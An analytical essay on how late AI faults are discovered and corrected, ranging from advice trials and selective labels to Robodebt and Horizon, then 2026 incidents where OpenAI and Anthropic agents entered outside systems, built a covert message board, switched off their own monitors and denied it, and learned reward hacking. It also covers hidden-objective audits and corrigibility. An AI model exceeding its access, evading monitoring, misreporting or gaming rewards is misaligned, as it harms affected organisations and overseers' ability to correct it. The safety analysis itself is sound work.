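*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) describes a trial by the UK AI Security Institute in which 2,302 people talked to the model GPT-4o for 20 minutes. Most discussed their health, career or relationships, and a control group discussed hobbies. Two to three weeks later, 75.6% of those who had discussed a personal problem reported following the model's advice, but their well-being was no better than the control group's. The researchers rated the stakes of the advised actions by how consequential, irreversible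 and time-consuming they were, and people followed high-stakes advice about as often as low-stakes advice. So users did not seem to take more care when they had less time to correct a mistake.

The advice in this trial was mostly sound. A second model screened every reply and had any that looked harmful regenerated, and a later manual review found that 0.09% of replies might have done harm. Without the screening, 22 participants, about 1%, would have seen at least one such reply. The trial can't show how long they would have taken to notice the bad advice, because none of them received it. Mood ratings after three weeks would also be a poor way to detect errors such as advice to ignore a mole that later proves to be cancer.

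*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial at 16 clinics in Kenya. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers, who have a three-year diploma rather than a medical degree, to work with or without a language model that commented on their notes. Of about 9,300 patients, 2.2% in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it had a treatment failure within 14 days. After the researchers adjusted for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favoured the AI slightly, but the difference was well within what chance could produce.

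An expert panel also read 1,000 of the model's most serious warnings and judged 42 of them unsafe or inappropriate to some degree. Patients' results could hardly have exposed these errors. If bad advice had caused a treatment failure in one patient in every 1,000, the AI group would have had about five extra failures on top of roughly 100, but chance alone typically changes the difference in failures between two groups of that size by about 14. The researchers cite simulations in which a trial would need more than 100,000 patients to detect modest differences in rare events such as deaths.

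A 14-day follow-up is reasonable for infections, which brought most of these patients to the clinic, but far too short for a chronic disease. Clinicians who worked with the AI were somewhat less likely to identify patients as at risk of type 2 diabetes. This result may be due to chance, because the researchers tested many outcomes without adjusting for the number of tests. If it is real, the missed patients could go years without symptoms, and all of them would be counted as successes at 14 days.

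*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* describes an experiment in which 1,298 people in Britain said what they would do in invented medical scenarios. Researchers randomly assigned each person to use one of three chatbots or to a control group, then compared their decisions with those of doctors. This is a good way to find wrong decisions quickly, but because the patients are invented, there are no outcomes to show whether the doctors were right.

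### Money advice

Studies of AI financial advice have tracked people's decisions but apparently not the results. Choi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Follow AI Advice?*, asked 400 South Korean employees to divide a hypothetical pension balance among eleven investment products. Each person then saw a recommendation from one of two models, which had been given the same information but produced different portfolios, one aggressive and one conservative. After seeing it, 81% changed their choice, nearly all toward the advice, and about 37% of the difference between the two recommendations carried over to the final portfolios. *My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (2025) gave AI-generated advice to actual customers of a large European savings bank and measured how closely their investment decisions matched it. MIT Sloan's *Half of Americans now ask AI for financial advice* reports that following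 AI advice would bring people closer to the saving patterns economists recommend, but this result comes from a model of people's working lives, not from real savers.

None of these studies could have observed the outcome yet, since a pension pays out decades after the saver chooses a portfolio. Even then, a saver could not tell from her own result whether the advice was bad. Suppose that following an AI system's advice lowers her return by one percentage point a year, compared with the portfolio she would otherwise have chosen, and that chance makes the two portfolios' returns differ by about eight points in a typical year. After n years the expected shortfall is n points, but chance alone produces a gap of about 8√n points. The shortfall reaches twice the size of the chance gap only after 256 years.

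A finance professor writes in Live Science that surveys of people who lost money through AI advice probably undercount the losses, because they include only the ones people noticed. He worries most about people who get a confident answer and therefore never call an adviser. They couldn't give a useful answer even to the right survey question, because they don't know what the adviser would have told them.

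Someone could still discover the bad portfolio by examining the advice itself. An auditor who gave the same information to several models, as Choi and colleagues did with two, would learn on the first day that they disagreed, but would then have to work out which model's advice, if any, suited the saver.

### Decisions that hide their own errors

A lender finds out that it should have refused a loan when the borrower stops paying, but it does not find out when it has refused a loan that it should have approved. Computer scientists call this the selective labels problem. A label is the true outcome against which people compare a prediction, and labels are selective when an earlier decision determines whose outcome anybody observes. According to *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, but medical statisticians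 had long studied a close relative, verification bias. If doctors give the definitive test for a disease only to patients who already look ill, a cheaper test that misses the disease in other patients will seem more accurate than it is.

*Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) distinguishes outcomes that exist but are hidden from outcomes that never occur. An untested patient either has heart disease or doesn't, and a later heart attack may reveal it. But a person who received no loan can neither repay it nor default. *Post-Rejection Follow-up Sampling* (2026) contrasts this with an automated trader that declines to buy a digital token and can later check the token's price to see what it missed. Refusing a borrower, bail applicant or job candidate leaves no such record unless someone makes a separate arrangement to observe the outcome.

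If a lender's AI system decides on 1,000 loan applications, finding all its errors would require knowing whether each applicant would have repaid.

| System's decision | Would repay | Would default | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approves | 570 | 30 | 600 |
| Refuses | 230 | 170 | 400 |

The lender sees only the first row, where the default rate is 5%, so the system looks excellent. But 230 of the system's 260 mistakes, or 88%, are in the second row. More than half of the people it refused would have repaid.

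Wrong refusals don't come to light with time, because their discovery rate in the earlier model is zero. The errors the lender does discover may even make its decisions worse, since each default is a reason to tighten the rules and nothing ever prompts the lender to loosen them. If tighter rules cut defaults from 30 to 20 but raise refusals of good applicants from 230 to 300, recorded errors fall by a third while actual errors rise from 260 to 320. If the lender then trains a new version of the system on its records, it trains only on people the old version approved. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) describes research in which evaluating credit algorithms on approved applicants systematically misstated their accuracy and fairness for all applicants.

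One remedy is to approve a few applicants against the system's advice. If the lender picks 40 of the 400 refusals at random and lends to them, it should see about 23 repay and 17 default. It could then estimate that between 42% and 73% of its refusals were mistakes, which is imprecise but much better than having no estimate. The defaults are the cost of the test. A court could not so easily run the same test by releasing people whom a system has labelled dangerous.

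A cheaper method is to compare decision-makers who differ in strictness, which *Learning with Selectively Labeled Data from Multiple Decision-makers* (2023) develops mathematically. Suppose a strict loan officer approves 600 of every 1,000 applicants and 30 default, while a lenient colleague with similar applicants approves 700 and 56 default. If the lenient officer approves everyone the strict one would, plus 100 more, then 26 of those 100 default and the strict officer would be wrong to refuse the other 74. The comparison can't show how many of the 300 applicants whom both refuse would have repaid. It is also impossible when one AI system makes every decision, so a lender that replaces all its officers with one model loses this way of finding the model's mistakes.

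The problem is harsher in medicine. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) studies predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine which patients' recovery can be observed. If a system predicts that an unconscious patient will not recover, and her doctors stop treatment for that reason, she dies and the prediction looks correct. Because experiments are not possible here, the paper relies on experts' estimates of what would probably have happened otherwise. These estimates are imperfect, and any mistake the experts share with the system will stay hidden.

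### Five older systems

Governments and companies were automating decisions long before ChatGPT, and we know how some of the older systems turned out. The table lists five, none of which was a language model. MiDAS, in Michigan, and Robodebt, in Australia, applied fixed rules to benefit records. Horizon was accounting software for British post offices. The Dutch tax authority and the American medical software company Epic used statistical models that gave each case a risk score.

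| System | In use from | First clear warning | Official recognition | Scale | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MiDAS | October 2013 | By April 2015, when claimants sued | December 2016, after a state review | About 40,000 accusations of fraud, most of them false | About $21 million in refunds by 2017; $20 million settlement in 2022 |
| Robodebt | 2015 trial, automated in 2016 | December 2014, internal legal advice | November 2019, in court | A$1.76 billion claimed unlawfully from about 433,000 people | Refunds, A$112 million in compensation, and a further A$475 million agreed in 2025 |
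| Dutch childcare benefits | 2013 (risk model) | August 2017, ombudsman's report on parents' complaints | December 2020, parliamentary inquiry | Tens of thousands of parents | At least €30,000 for each recognised victim |
| Epic sepsis model | By 2018 | June 2021, published study | 2022, when Epic revised the model | Hundreds of hospitals | New version, for hospitals to train on their own data |
| Horizon | 1999 | 2000, reports from branch managers | December 2019, High Court judgment | More than 900 convictions | Act of Parliament quashing convictions in 2024; over £1 billion in payments by mid-2025 |

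The Epic model is the only one of the five whose errors went largely unseen. It warned hospital staff that a patient might be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested it in 2021 on 38,455 hospital stays. It missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases and raised alerts for 18% of all patients. It scored 0.63 on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect ranking, while Epic had reported scores of 0.76 to 0.83.

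Epic disputed the result, but the records that exposed the weakness had been in the hospital's computers all along. A doctor who recognises sepsis without an alert treats the patient and moves on, and a case the doctor misses looks like those missed before the model existed. Each case looked ordinary, so a hospital had little reason to doubt the developer's figures until somebody put thousands of cases together and counted how often the model had failed to alert.

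### Errors that the victims reported

In the other four cases, the people affected knew that something was wrong, often at once. A woman who receives a demand for a debt she doesn't owe can check it against her own payslips. If an error counts as discovered when the first person recognises it, the discovery delay was weeks or months. Most of the years in the table were repair delay, while officials denied the problem or blamed individuals.

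Robodebt wrongly assumed that income arrives evenly through the year. The scheme divided a person's annual earnings, as recorded by the tax office, by 26 to estimate income for each fortnight. Somebody who earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost his job and properly claimed benefits in the second half, appeared to have earned A$1,000 in every fortnight, including the 13 when he had earned nothing. The scheme then told him to repay the benefits unless he could disprove the estimate. MiDAS made the same kind of mistake, spreading earnings evenly over three months. Like the payroll program's assumption of one contract per person, this averaging was a latent failure triggered by an ordinary event in a claimant's life.

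A royal commission set out the scheme's history in 2023. Australian government lawyers had advised in December 2014, before the scheme's first trial, that the law did not allow debts calculated this way. When claimants challenged their debts before a tribunal, some of its members reached the same conclusion, including Terry Carney, the scholar whose article Deloitte later cited under a false title. The government did not appeal against those rulings and the tribunal did not publish them, so each one cancelled a single debt and left the scheme running. This is the local correction in Westrum's table, which fixes one case and removes the evidence. The government conceded only in November 2019, when Deanna Amato's case reached the Federal Court.

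Another defect in Michigan's system let the appeal deadline pass before some people knew they had been accused of fraud. MiDAS sent its questions to claimants' online accounts, which many no longer used because they had found work, and treated a failure to reply as evidence of fraud. Claimants had 30 days to appeal, but some learned of the accusation only when the state seized a tax refund or part of their wages, often well after the 30 days had passed. When the agency reviewed 22,427 of the automatic findings, it reversed 93% of them.

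In the Netherlands, the risk model selected applications for officials to examine, and the officials made the decisions. They demanded the whole of a year's allowance back over small mistakes such as a missing document, which left some families owing tens of thousands of euros. The highest administrative court accepted this strict reading of the law until October 2019, so parents who knew they had not committed fraud could complain through the proper channels and still lose. The government resigned over the affair in January 2021. The model's contribution is hard to separate from that of the law and the officials, and a better model would not have protected a parent whom it still sent for review.

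Horizon's faults took the longest to come to light. The software showed false shortfalls in branch accounts, and the Post Office held the branch managers, called subpostmasters, responsible for the money. Some made up the difference from their own savings, which balanced the accounts and hid the fault. Others went to prison. The Post Office told many subpostmasters that nobody else had reported such problems. Without access to the software, they could not show that it was faulty, and courts presumed that a computer was working properly unless there was evidence to the contrary. In 2009 the magazine *Computer Weekly* published the stories of seven subpostmasters together, which made it much harder to treat each as a lone thief or a bad bookkeeper, but the High Court did not give its judgment until 2019.

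The remedies came too late for some of the victims. The public inquiry concluded in 2025 that at least 13 people may have killed themselves because of the Horizon affair. Many of the payments went to retired people who had lost their businesses and reputations twenty years earlier.

### Language models in official decisions

The best-documented failures of current AI systems in official decisions come from courts. In July 2025 a federal judge in Mississippi issued a temporary order against a state law that restricted teaching about diversity in public schools. A law clerk had used a generative AI tool. Dechert's *AI Hallucinations Take Center Stage* (2026) lists the order's errors, which included a citation of a nonexistent appeal decision, wrong parties, invented passages of the state law, and statements by fictitious people. The state's lawyers pointed out problems within days. The judge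 called them clerical and said they had not affected his reasoning, but the appeal court did not accept this. The errors were not fully corrected until 22 October 2026, 15 months after the order, when the appeal court vacated the injunction that had followed and moved the case to another judge.

Dechert also describes an Oklahoma state judge who used ChatGPT for research and later admitted that one of his orders cited two cases that do not exist. A judge's order normally gets less scrutiny than a lawyer's brief because nobody has to answer it. The losing side has to notice the error and be able to afford an appeal. Mississippi had its attorney general's office to do this, but a tenant or benefit claimant may have nobody to help.

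No scandal on the scale of Robodebt seems to have emerged from a language model so far, but that is weak reassurance only four years after ChatGPT's release. In 2003, four years after introducing Horizon, the Post Office ended the contract of Alan Bates, the subpostmaster who later led the case against it. Robodebt lasted more than four years from its first pilot to its defeat in court, even though hundreds of thousands of people received similar letters and could compare them.

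People might find a language model's errors harder to compare than those of a fixed rule. A fixed rule makes the same mistake in every similar case, so a few victims who find each other can work out what the mistake is. An office that used a language model to write its refusals could give each applicant a different and plausible reason. Two people wrongly refused because of the same false assumption might compare their letters and see nothing in common. The office could find the pattern by running the same case through the model with one detail changed at a time, but only if it had kept the cases and somebody thought to look.

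## How late do AI developers discover faults in their own systems?

AI developers usually store transcripts of what a model did in training and testing, often with the reasoning it wrote out, so they can look for a mistake months later. An office that refuses loans or benefits may throw away comparable records of its decisions. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic reviewed their records and discovered that their models had entered other organisations' computers without permission. Their reports give enough dates to measure several kinds of delay separately.

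Most of the 2026 cases involve agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by running programs and using websites. The developers were training or testing them in restricted environments, often with fewer safeguards than the versions customers use.

In the table, discovery means that someone at the developer recognised the fault, even if outsiders had noticed it first. Correction means stopping the behaviour or closing the weakness it exposed.

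| Fault | Date | Discovered | Fault to discovery | Discovery to correction | Discovery to disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o flatters its users | 24–25 April 2025 | 27 April | 2 to 3 days | 1 to 2 days | 2 days |
| Requests to Claude go to the wrong servers | From 5 August 2025 | Late August | Over 3 weeks | About a week | About 3 weeks |
| Claude models enter three organisations' systems | From April 2026 | 23–24 July | 12 to 16 weeks for the earliest | Same day | 3 days to the organisations, 6 to the public |
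| OpenAI agents set up a message board | 12 May 2026 | Late May, by one team | About 2 weeks | About 8 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agent enters an Australian Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | At most 55 days | At least 34 days | At least 29 days to the agency, 43 to the public |
| OpenAI model spends from a cryptocurrency wallet without permission | 26 June 2026 | September | 10 to 14 weeks | Not stated | 2 to 6 weeks |
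| OpenAI agents attack Hugging Face | From 11 July 2026 | 20 July | 9 days | Hugging Face had already acted | 1 day |

### Faults that users can see

OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, on 24 and 25 April 2025. The new version flattered people and agreed with them too readily, and users soon posted examples online. By 27 April, OpenAI's staff were sure something was wrong, according to the company's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). They changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version the next day.

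The flattery in OpenAI's update came to light quickly because many people received the update at once and a single reply was often enough to show the fault. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said before the release that the model felt slightly off, but the company went ahead because its usual tests gave good results and users in small trials seemed to like the new version. It had no test for flattery before release. It had also used people's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training the update. People tend to enjoy flattery, so testing whether they like the answers won't catch it.

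In *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), Anthropic described three bugs that had lowered the quality of its Claude models' answers. The first, on 5 August 2025, sent about 0.8% of requests for one model, Sonnet 4, to servers set up for a different purpose. A routine change on 29 August made this much worse, and in the worst hour, on 31 August, the bug affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Some users had complained since early August, but Anthropic could not at first tell their complaints from the usual ones, and it opened an investigation only late in the month.

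An individual user could hardly have noticed the first stage. If 5% of a model's answers are poor without the bug, and the bug spoils half of the answers it affects, the share of poor answers rises to 5.4%. Someone who asks 100 questions gets about five poor answers either way. Anthropic could have detected the change by scoring roughly 12,000 answers, if it had a reliable way to score them. Its tests missed the bugs partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. Privacy rules also limited which conversations its engineers could read.

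Another of the three bugs is a latent failure in Reason's sense. In December 2024, engineers noticed that some servers occasionally dropped the most likely next word, and they added a workaround. In late August 2025 they rewrote that part of the code and, believing they had removed the root cause, took the workaround out. This exposed a second fault that the workaround had been hiding, in the compiler that translates the code for the servers' chips.

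Developers can also search users' conversations for faults that nobody has reported. OpenAI's alignment research blog describes using AI systems to review millions of conversations. Those in which the user's mood worsened were roughly twice as likely to contain breaches of the company's published rules for its models, and some of the faults seemed imperceptible to users. Looking for worsening moods should help developers detect a model that starts giving worse answers, but it would probably be less useful for detecting flattery, which tends to improve the user's mood.

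### Records that nobody had read

Anthropic began reviewing its test records on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI announced that its agents had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the company stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day and had identified three incidents by the next. In each, a model searching for a hidden piece of information in a practice exercise had gained access to a real organisation's systems. The model's instructions said it had no internet access, but it did because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the company that supplied the test environments.

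The earliest incident happened in April, so it had gone unnoticed for 12 to 16 weeks, but finding it took about a day once somebody looked. Anthropic lists several measures that could have exposed the problem sooner, including monitoring the tests in real time and carefully checking every route to the internet before testing began.

Occasional spot checks would probably have missed the incidents, which involved six of the 141,006 test runs that Anthropic reviewed, or about one in 23,500. A reviewer who read 1,000 runs chosen at random would have had a 4% chance of seeing any of the six. A 95% chance would have required reading about 55,000 runs.

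Most of the affected organisations did not notice either. The two that Anthropic had reached by 30 July had not detected anything. Services Australia, which runs the public health insurance scheme Medicare, missed the entry into its statistics portal. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed at a parliamentary hearing that the agency might never have discovered the entry if OpenAI had not written. The Australian government's investigation will also examine why its own systems missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

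Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the intrusion and disclosed it on 16 July, before OpenAI had linked the intrusion to its own agents. According to the software developer Simon Willison's *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (2026), OpenAI learned of its responsibility when it asked Hugging Face to revoke some credentials and heard that they were already revoked. In one of Anthropic's incidents, an outsider also acted before the developer knew of the fault. A Claude model uploaded a harmful package to PyPI, a public software library. PyPI's security systems removed it automatically after about an hour, by which time 15 computers had run it.

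Hugging Face's detection may have shortened the delay at other companies. OpenAI's disclosure followed it, Anthropic's review followed OpenAI's disclosure, and Meta reported in the following weeks that its models had got into real systems during tests. OpenAI also extended its own search, which uncovered the Medicare breach, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Because these discoveries were not independent, a single missed detection might have delayed several of them.

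### Warnings inside OpenAI

OpenAI had evidence of its agents' behaviour well before they reached Hugging Face. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first note between agents to 12 May. The agents were using a software server as a message board, although many of them were supposed to work alone. In late May an internal team saw an agent using the board and agents reaching the internet without permission. A security tool raised an alert on 27 June, and on-call staff traced it to the board but decided that the test could continue, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

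On 4 July the agents' heavy use took the server down. The security team opened an incident the next day, closed one of the routes the agents had used, and rebuilt the server, which wiped the message board. By 8 July the agents had a new board, and three days later the attack on Hugging Face began.

OpenAI discovered the message board within about two weeks, if discovery means the first person recognising the fault. But the managers handling the July outage did not know about the board or what it meant. Rebuilding the server was a local correction in Westrum's classification. For a large organisation, a better measure may be the time until someone with the authority to stop the system understands what is wrong. By that measure the delay was nearly ten weeks, because OpenAI began stopping the tests only after another alert on 19 July.

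OpenAI concedes that it should have responded faster to some of the early signs. The independent report by METR and Redwood Research, published alongside OpenAI's own, doesn't settle how serious those signs were. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the two organisations to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July.

OpenAI had monitoring programs that read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that the version it now uses would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face. That estimate is probably optimistic as a guide to the next incident, because OpenAI had used what it learned from this one to make the monitors better at catching the same kinds of behaviour.

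A new rule shortens the time between discovering a fault and correcting it. Responders to a severe alert are expected to pause the activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If the 27 June alert had counted as severe, this rule could have stopped the agents two weeks before the attack.

The investigation also uncovered a fault in training. During one of the training runs that produced the model mainly responsible for the attack, agents searched more and more often for hidden files or weaknesses in their surroundings, and the scoring program sometimes rewarded them for it. One agent received a high reward for copying the software it was supposed to recreate. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes an essay by the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio, who explains that when a scoring program misses the cheating, "such cheats become more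 likely next time". Unlike a seized bearing, which stays as it is until somebody needs the pump, this kind of fault grows stronger while nobody notices it. It also can't be fixed afterwards by correcting a single faulty line. OpenAI deactivated the model, which it had never intended to release.

### From knowing to telling

When a fault exposes a weakness in someone else's system, the developer can't fix that weakness alone, so the repair starts with telling the owner. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the Medicare case from documents tabled in Australia's parliament. An OpenAI agent researching medical spending entered the portal early on 19 June (18 June in the United States). OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, and it emailed Services Australia on 10 September. The email went to an address for tip-offs from the public, and staff first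 saw it about 36 hours later. They confirmed the weakness on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening.

The portal stayed open for at least 34 days after OpenAI discovered the problem, and for 30 of them nobody at the agency knew about it. The harm seems to have been small. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records, and the agency rated the impact as low. But anyone else who found the same weakness could have used it in the meantime.

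OpenAI attributed the gap to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took 'way too long'*. Kwon later told the inquiry that the company had learned to inform people sooner, even with partial information. Three days after identifying its incidents, Anthropic contacted the organisations its models had entered. It had only three to contact, while OpenAI has informed more than 100, but that difference hardly explains a month's delay over a government health portal.

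OpenAI had also decided not to report one earlier case separately. According to Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website*, the company's agents had written to DSEwiki, a German wiki for software developers, in an episode that closely resembled the beginning of the Hugging Face attack. The wiki had received about 20 edits in the previous decade. Outside researchers found roughly 17,000 posts there and rebuilt the deleted pages from the edit history, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026). The researchers published their findings on 4 September, and OpenAI acknowledged the episode the next day.

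Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident* reproduces a statement in which OpenAI said it had considered the wiki incident similar to other misbehaviour it had already disclosed. OpenAI added that AI developers had no clear standard for reporting such cases. The first explanation fits Turner's account of the incubation period.

On 16 September OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour, along with six cases that did not include the Medicare breach. According to Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*, cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", which allows delay on security grounds. Those grounds are a reason to delay publication, but they do not justify keeping the weakness from the owner of the affected system.

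Official deadlines could shorten this last interval. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* describes a European Union code that gives developers five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach to the authorities and 15 days to report serious harm to health, rights, property or the environment. The time runs from when the developer becomes aware of the incident, so the code does not shorten the weeks before discovery. The deadline never starts for a company that misses an incident because it does not read its transcripts. Regulators would need a separate rule requiring developers to search for incidents.

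### What the searches have not found

On 28 July OpenAI (2026) reported that, apart from the Hugging Face intrusion, its review was finding a small number of cases in which its models had used exposed credentials on other services. By the time of Kwon's hearing, the company had told more than 100 organisations about incidents and was spending over $500,000 a day on AI models that searched about 50 petabytes of data. The counts of cases and organisations do not measure exactly the same thing, but they show that an early progress report may be a poor guide to the final total.

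By mid-October, OpenAI's disclosure page listed 19 incidents. Forlini reports that most had occurred in May or June and that OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later. Its agents may have misbehaved less since then, which is plausible because OpenAI has blocked them from the live internet during training and tests. But unfound-error bias would produce a similar pattern, because more recent faults may not have been found yet. OpenAI took two or three months to discover three of the four June incidents it added in October, and at that pace it would only just be discovering faults from August.

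Newer faults may also affect the monitoring itself. The Korea Times' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own safety monitors* (2026) reports that on 3 October an OpenAI agent repairing a testing system switched off alerts intended for the security team. Another agent removed its own monitor while copying code, then told the programmer it had not. The Pulse of NH's *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) gives 6 October as the date of discovery. OpenAI reported both cases on 20 October, much sooner than those from the summer, and said it had seen several other instances of agents launching software with monitoring switched off.

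A monitor that is switched off looks the same as one watching a well-behaved agent, because neither produces alerts. As with the standby pump, the remedy is a regular test. A separate system could send a harmless alert every hour and check that it arrived, provided the agent could not alter that system too.

### Searching for a planted fault

Incident reports cannot show how many faults a search misses, so some researchers have used error seeding, in which they plant a fault in an AI model and ask others to find it.

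In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues trained a model to give answers it had learned reward models score highly, even when users would not want them. A reward model is a program that scores a model's answers during training. The researchers first trained the model on invented documents about the quirks of reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that include chocolate. They then trained it to exploit most of these quirks, and it went on to exploit some that they had left out of this second stage, which suggests it had acquired a general objective and not just a list of habits. They also trained it not to reveal the objective when asked.

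Four teams then had up to three days to investigate the model without knowing its objective. Three could examine the model's internal workings and search its training data, and all three identified the objective. The fourth could only talk to the model, as a customer would, and did not find it.

The result suggests that access matters, but it comes from only four teams and one model. Even if access made no difference and one team was bound to fail, the team with the least access would have had a one-in-four chance of being the one that failed. The objective was also unusually easy to trace, because the training data contained documents describing the quirks the model was exploiting. GPT-4o's flattery, by contrast, came from a change in how training rewarded answers, and a search of the training text alone might not have revealed it.

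Later experiments have used AI systems as the auditors. In 2025 Anthropic built an agent that investigated the same model and found the objective in 13% of its attempts, or 42% when another agent combined the results of many investigations. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger test of 56 models, each with one of 14 kinds of planted behaviour that it doesn't admit to when asked. The auditing agent did best with tools that used a second model to generate varied questions for the model being audited. Tools that examine a model's internal workings sometimes helped, but several tools that performed well by themselves did not help the agent.

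This seems to conflict with the failure of the team that could only converse with its model, but the other three teams may have benefited more from the training data than from looking inside the model. *AuditBench* also somewhat supports the doubt about planted documents, because the agent found behaviours more easily when the researchers had instilled them through documents than through example conversations. Natural faults may be closer to the behaviours instilled through conversations, since they often arise from the answers that training rewards.

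The auditors in the first experiment also knew that there was a fault to find. In ordinary use, most of the models they checked would have no serious hidden fault. Suppose one model in 20 does, and an audit detects three-quarters of such faults but raises a false alarm for a tenth of the sound models. Only 28% of the models it flags would then be faulty. A clean result would still be useful, reducing the chance of a fault from 5% to 1.4%. But if the audit detects three-quarters of planted faults and only a fifth of natural ones, a clean result would reduce the chance of a natural fault only to 4.5%.

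To measure that difference, developers could give auditors models whose faults arose by accident. OpenAI says it encrypted the model behind the Hugging Face attack and restricted access to it, so the company could presumably provide that model. The auditors would have to be people who hadn't read about the incident.

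## How often would AI errors surface too late to correct?

An audit that exposes a fault in an AI model is useful only if somebody can then change the model. One of the main arguments for building AI systems that follow instructions is that if the people in charge have made a mistake, they can tell the system to stop and then fix the mistake. A system that acts on its own values might resist, because changing those values would prevent it from pursuing them. The argument seems sound, but it applies only once somebody has noticed the mistake.

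### The case for an AI that accepts correction

In *Instruction-following AGI is easier and more likely than value aligned AGI*, Herd (2024) proposes that the central goal of artificial general intelligence (AGI) should be to follow instructions from its principals, the people or bodies it is meant to obey. By AGI he means an AI that has goals, understands itself and keeps learning on its own. Developers who build in human values have to specify them correctly before launch, and Herd thinks nobody is close to being able to do that. The principals of an instruction-following AI can decide what they want as they go, and can change the system if it drifts or if they find that they gave it the wrong aim.

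Herd suggests that principals could find this out by telling the AI to be truthful, asking how it would interpret various commands, and instructing it to predict the consequences of a major step and check with them before taking it. He compares such an AI to a good employee who, asked to open a European division, consults the boss before spending the whole budget. In the payroll example, a system that checked in this way might have asked whether anyone could hold two contracts, but only if it had treated the point as uncertain, which neither the developer nor the colleague who reviewed the code had done.

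Herd limits his claim to a slow takeoff, in which months or years pass between AI of roughly human ability and AI far beyond it. In a fast takeoff, principals would have no time to ask questions and re-engineer the system.

AI researchers call a system corrigible if it lets people correct it. In *Corrigibility*, Christiano (2017) also wants AI systems to help him find out whether he built the right AI and to keep him informed so that he avoids unpleasant surprises. This is close to Collingridge's use of the word, which applied to a decision only if people could discover its mistakes cheaply as well as undo them.

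Christiano also argues that small errors in a corrigible system should shrink over time. Even a system with only a rough idea of what its overseer wants can predict that the overseer would like that idea to become more accurate, so it would help improve it and would design successors that do the same. He admits that a system that learns this behaviour from examples may fail in unfamiliar conditions. The argument also works best for errors that the system or the overseer can notice. If they share a false assumption, neither has a reason to correct the other.

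In *Problems with instruction-following as an alignment target* (2025), Herd writes that aligning an AI to follow instructions is harder than he first thought, though probably still easier than giving it human values. Current training rewards a system for carrying out the last instruction it received. A capable system couldn't finish that task if somebody shut it down or changed its goal, so it would have a reason to prevent both. Herd suggests standing instructions in order of priority: shut down if told to, stay open to future instructions, and only then carry out the latest one. He also expects AGI to remember its own conclusions about how to interpret its goals, which could change its behaviour after release and introduce faults that earlier checks couldn't catch.

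### How much does accepting correction help?

Suppose a fault in an AI system's goals will do serious harm one year after release. If the system successfully resists correction, the harm happens however early people find the fault. If it accepts correction, then, as in the earlier example, an average discovery delay of two years and a three-month repair mean that the fix comes too late in 69% of cases. An instant repair would reduce that only to 61%.

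An AI system that accepts instructions can also lengthen the correction window by consulting its principals before doing anything irreversible. If this postpones the harm by another year, the share of errors discovered too late falls from 69% to 42%. Cutting the average discovery delay from two years to three months would help much more, reducing the share to 5% even without the extra year.

Corrigibility does remove one cause of late discovery. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) explains that an AI agent without it can have an incentive to hide information that would lead people to change its goals. But nobody was hiding the flaw in most of the latent failures described so far, including the netfilter leak, which went unfixed for nineteen years.

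The argument also covers fewer errors than it may seem to, because it concerns only mistakes in the AI's own goals. The payroll program can't resist correction, whichever kind of AI wrote it. An AI with good values of its own would presumably help fix the program too, and might look for such errors without being told.

### Problems that nobody sees

In most technical fields, engineers try a design, see what goes wrong and improve it. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, Wentworth (2022) thinks people will probably survive advanced AI if this method works for it, so he concentrates on how it could fail. Often it fails because people can't see what went wrong. If a manager pays programmers to reduce the error messages on her dashboard, they will fix some errors and make others silent. Wentworth sees the same danger in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to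 give answers that people rate highly. This training removes faults that the raters notice and favours those they overlook.

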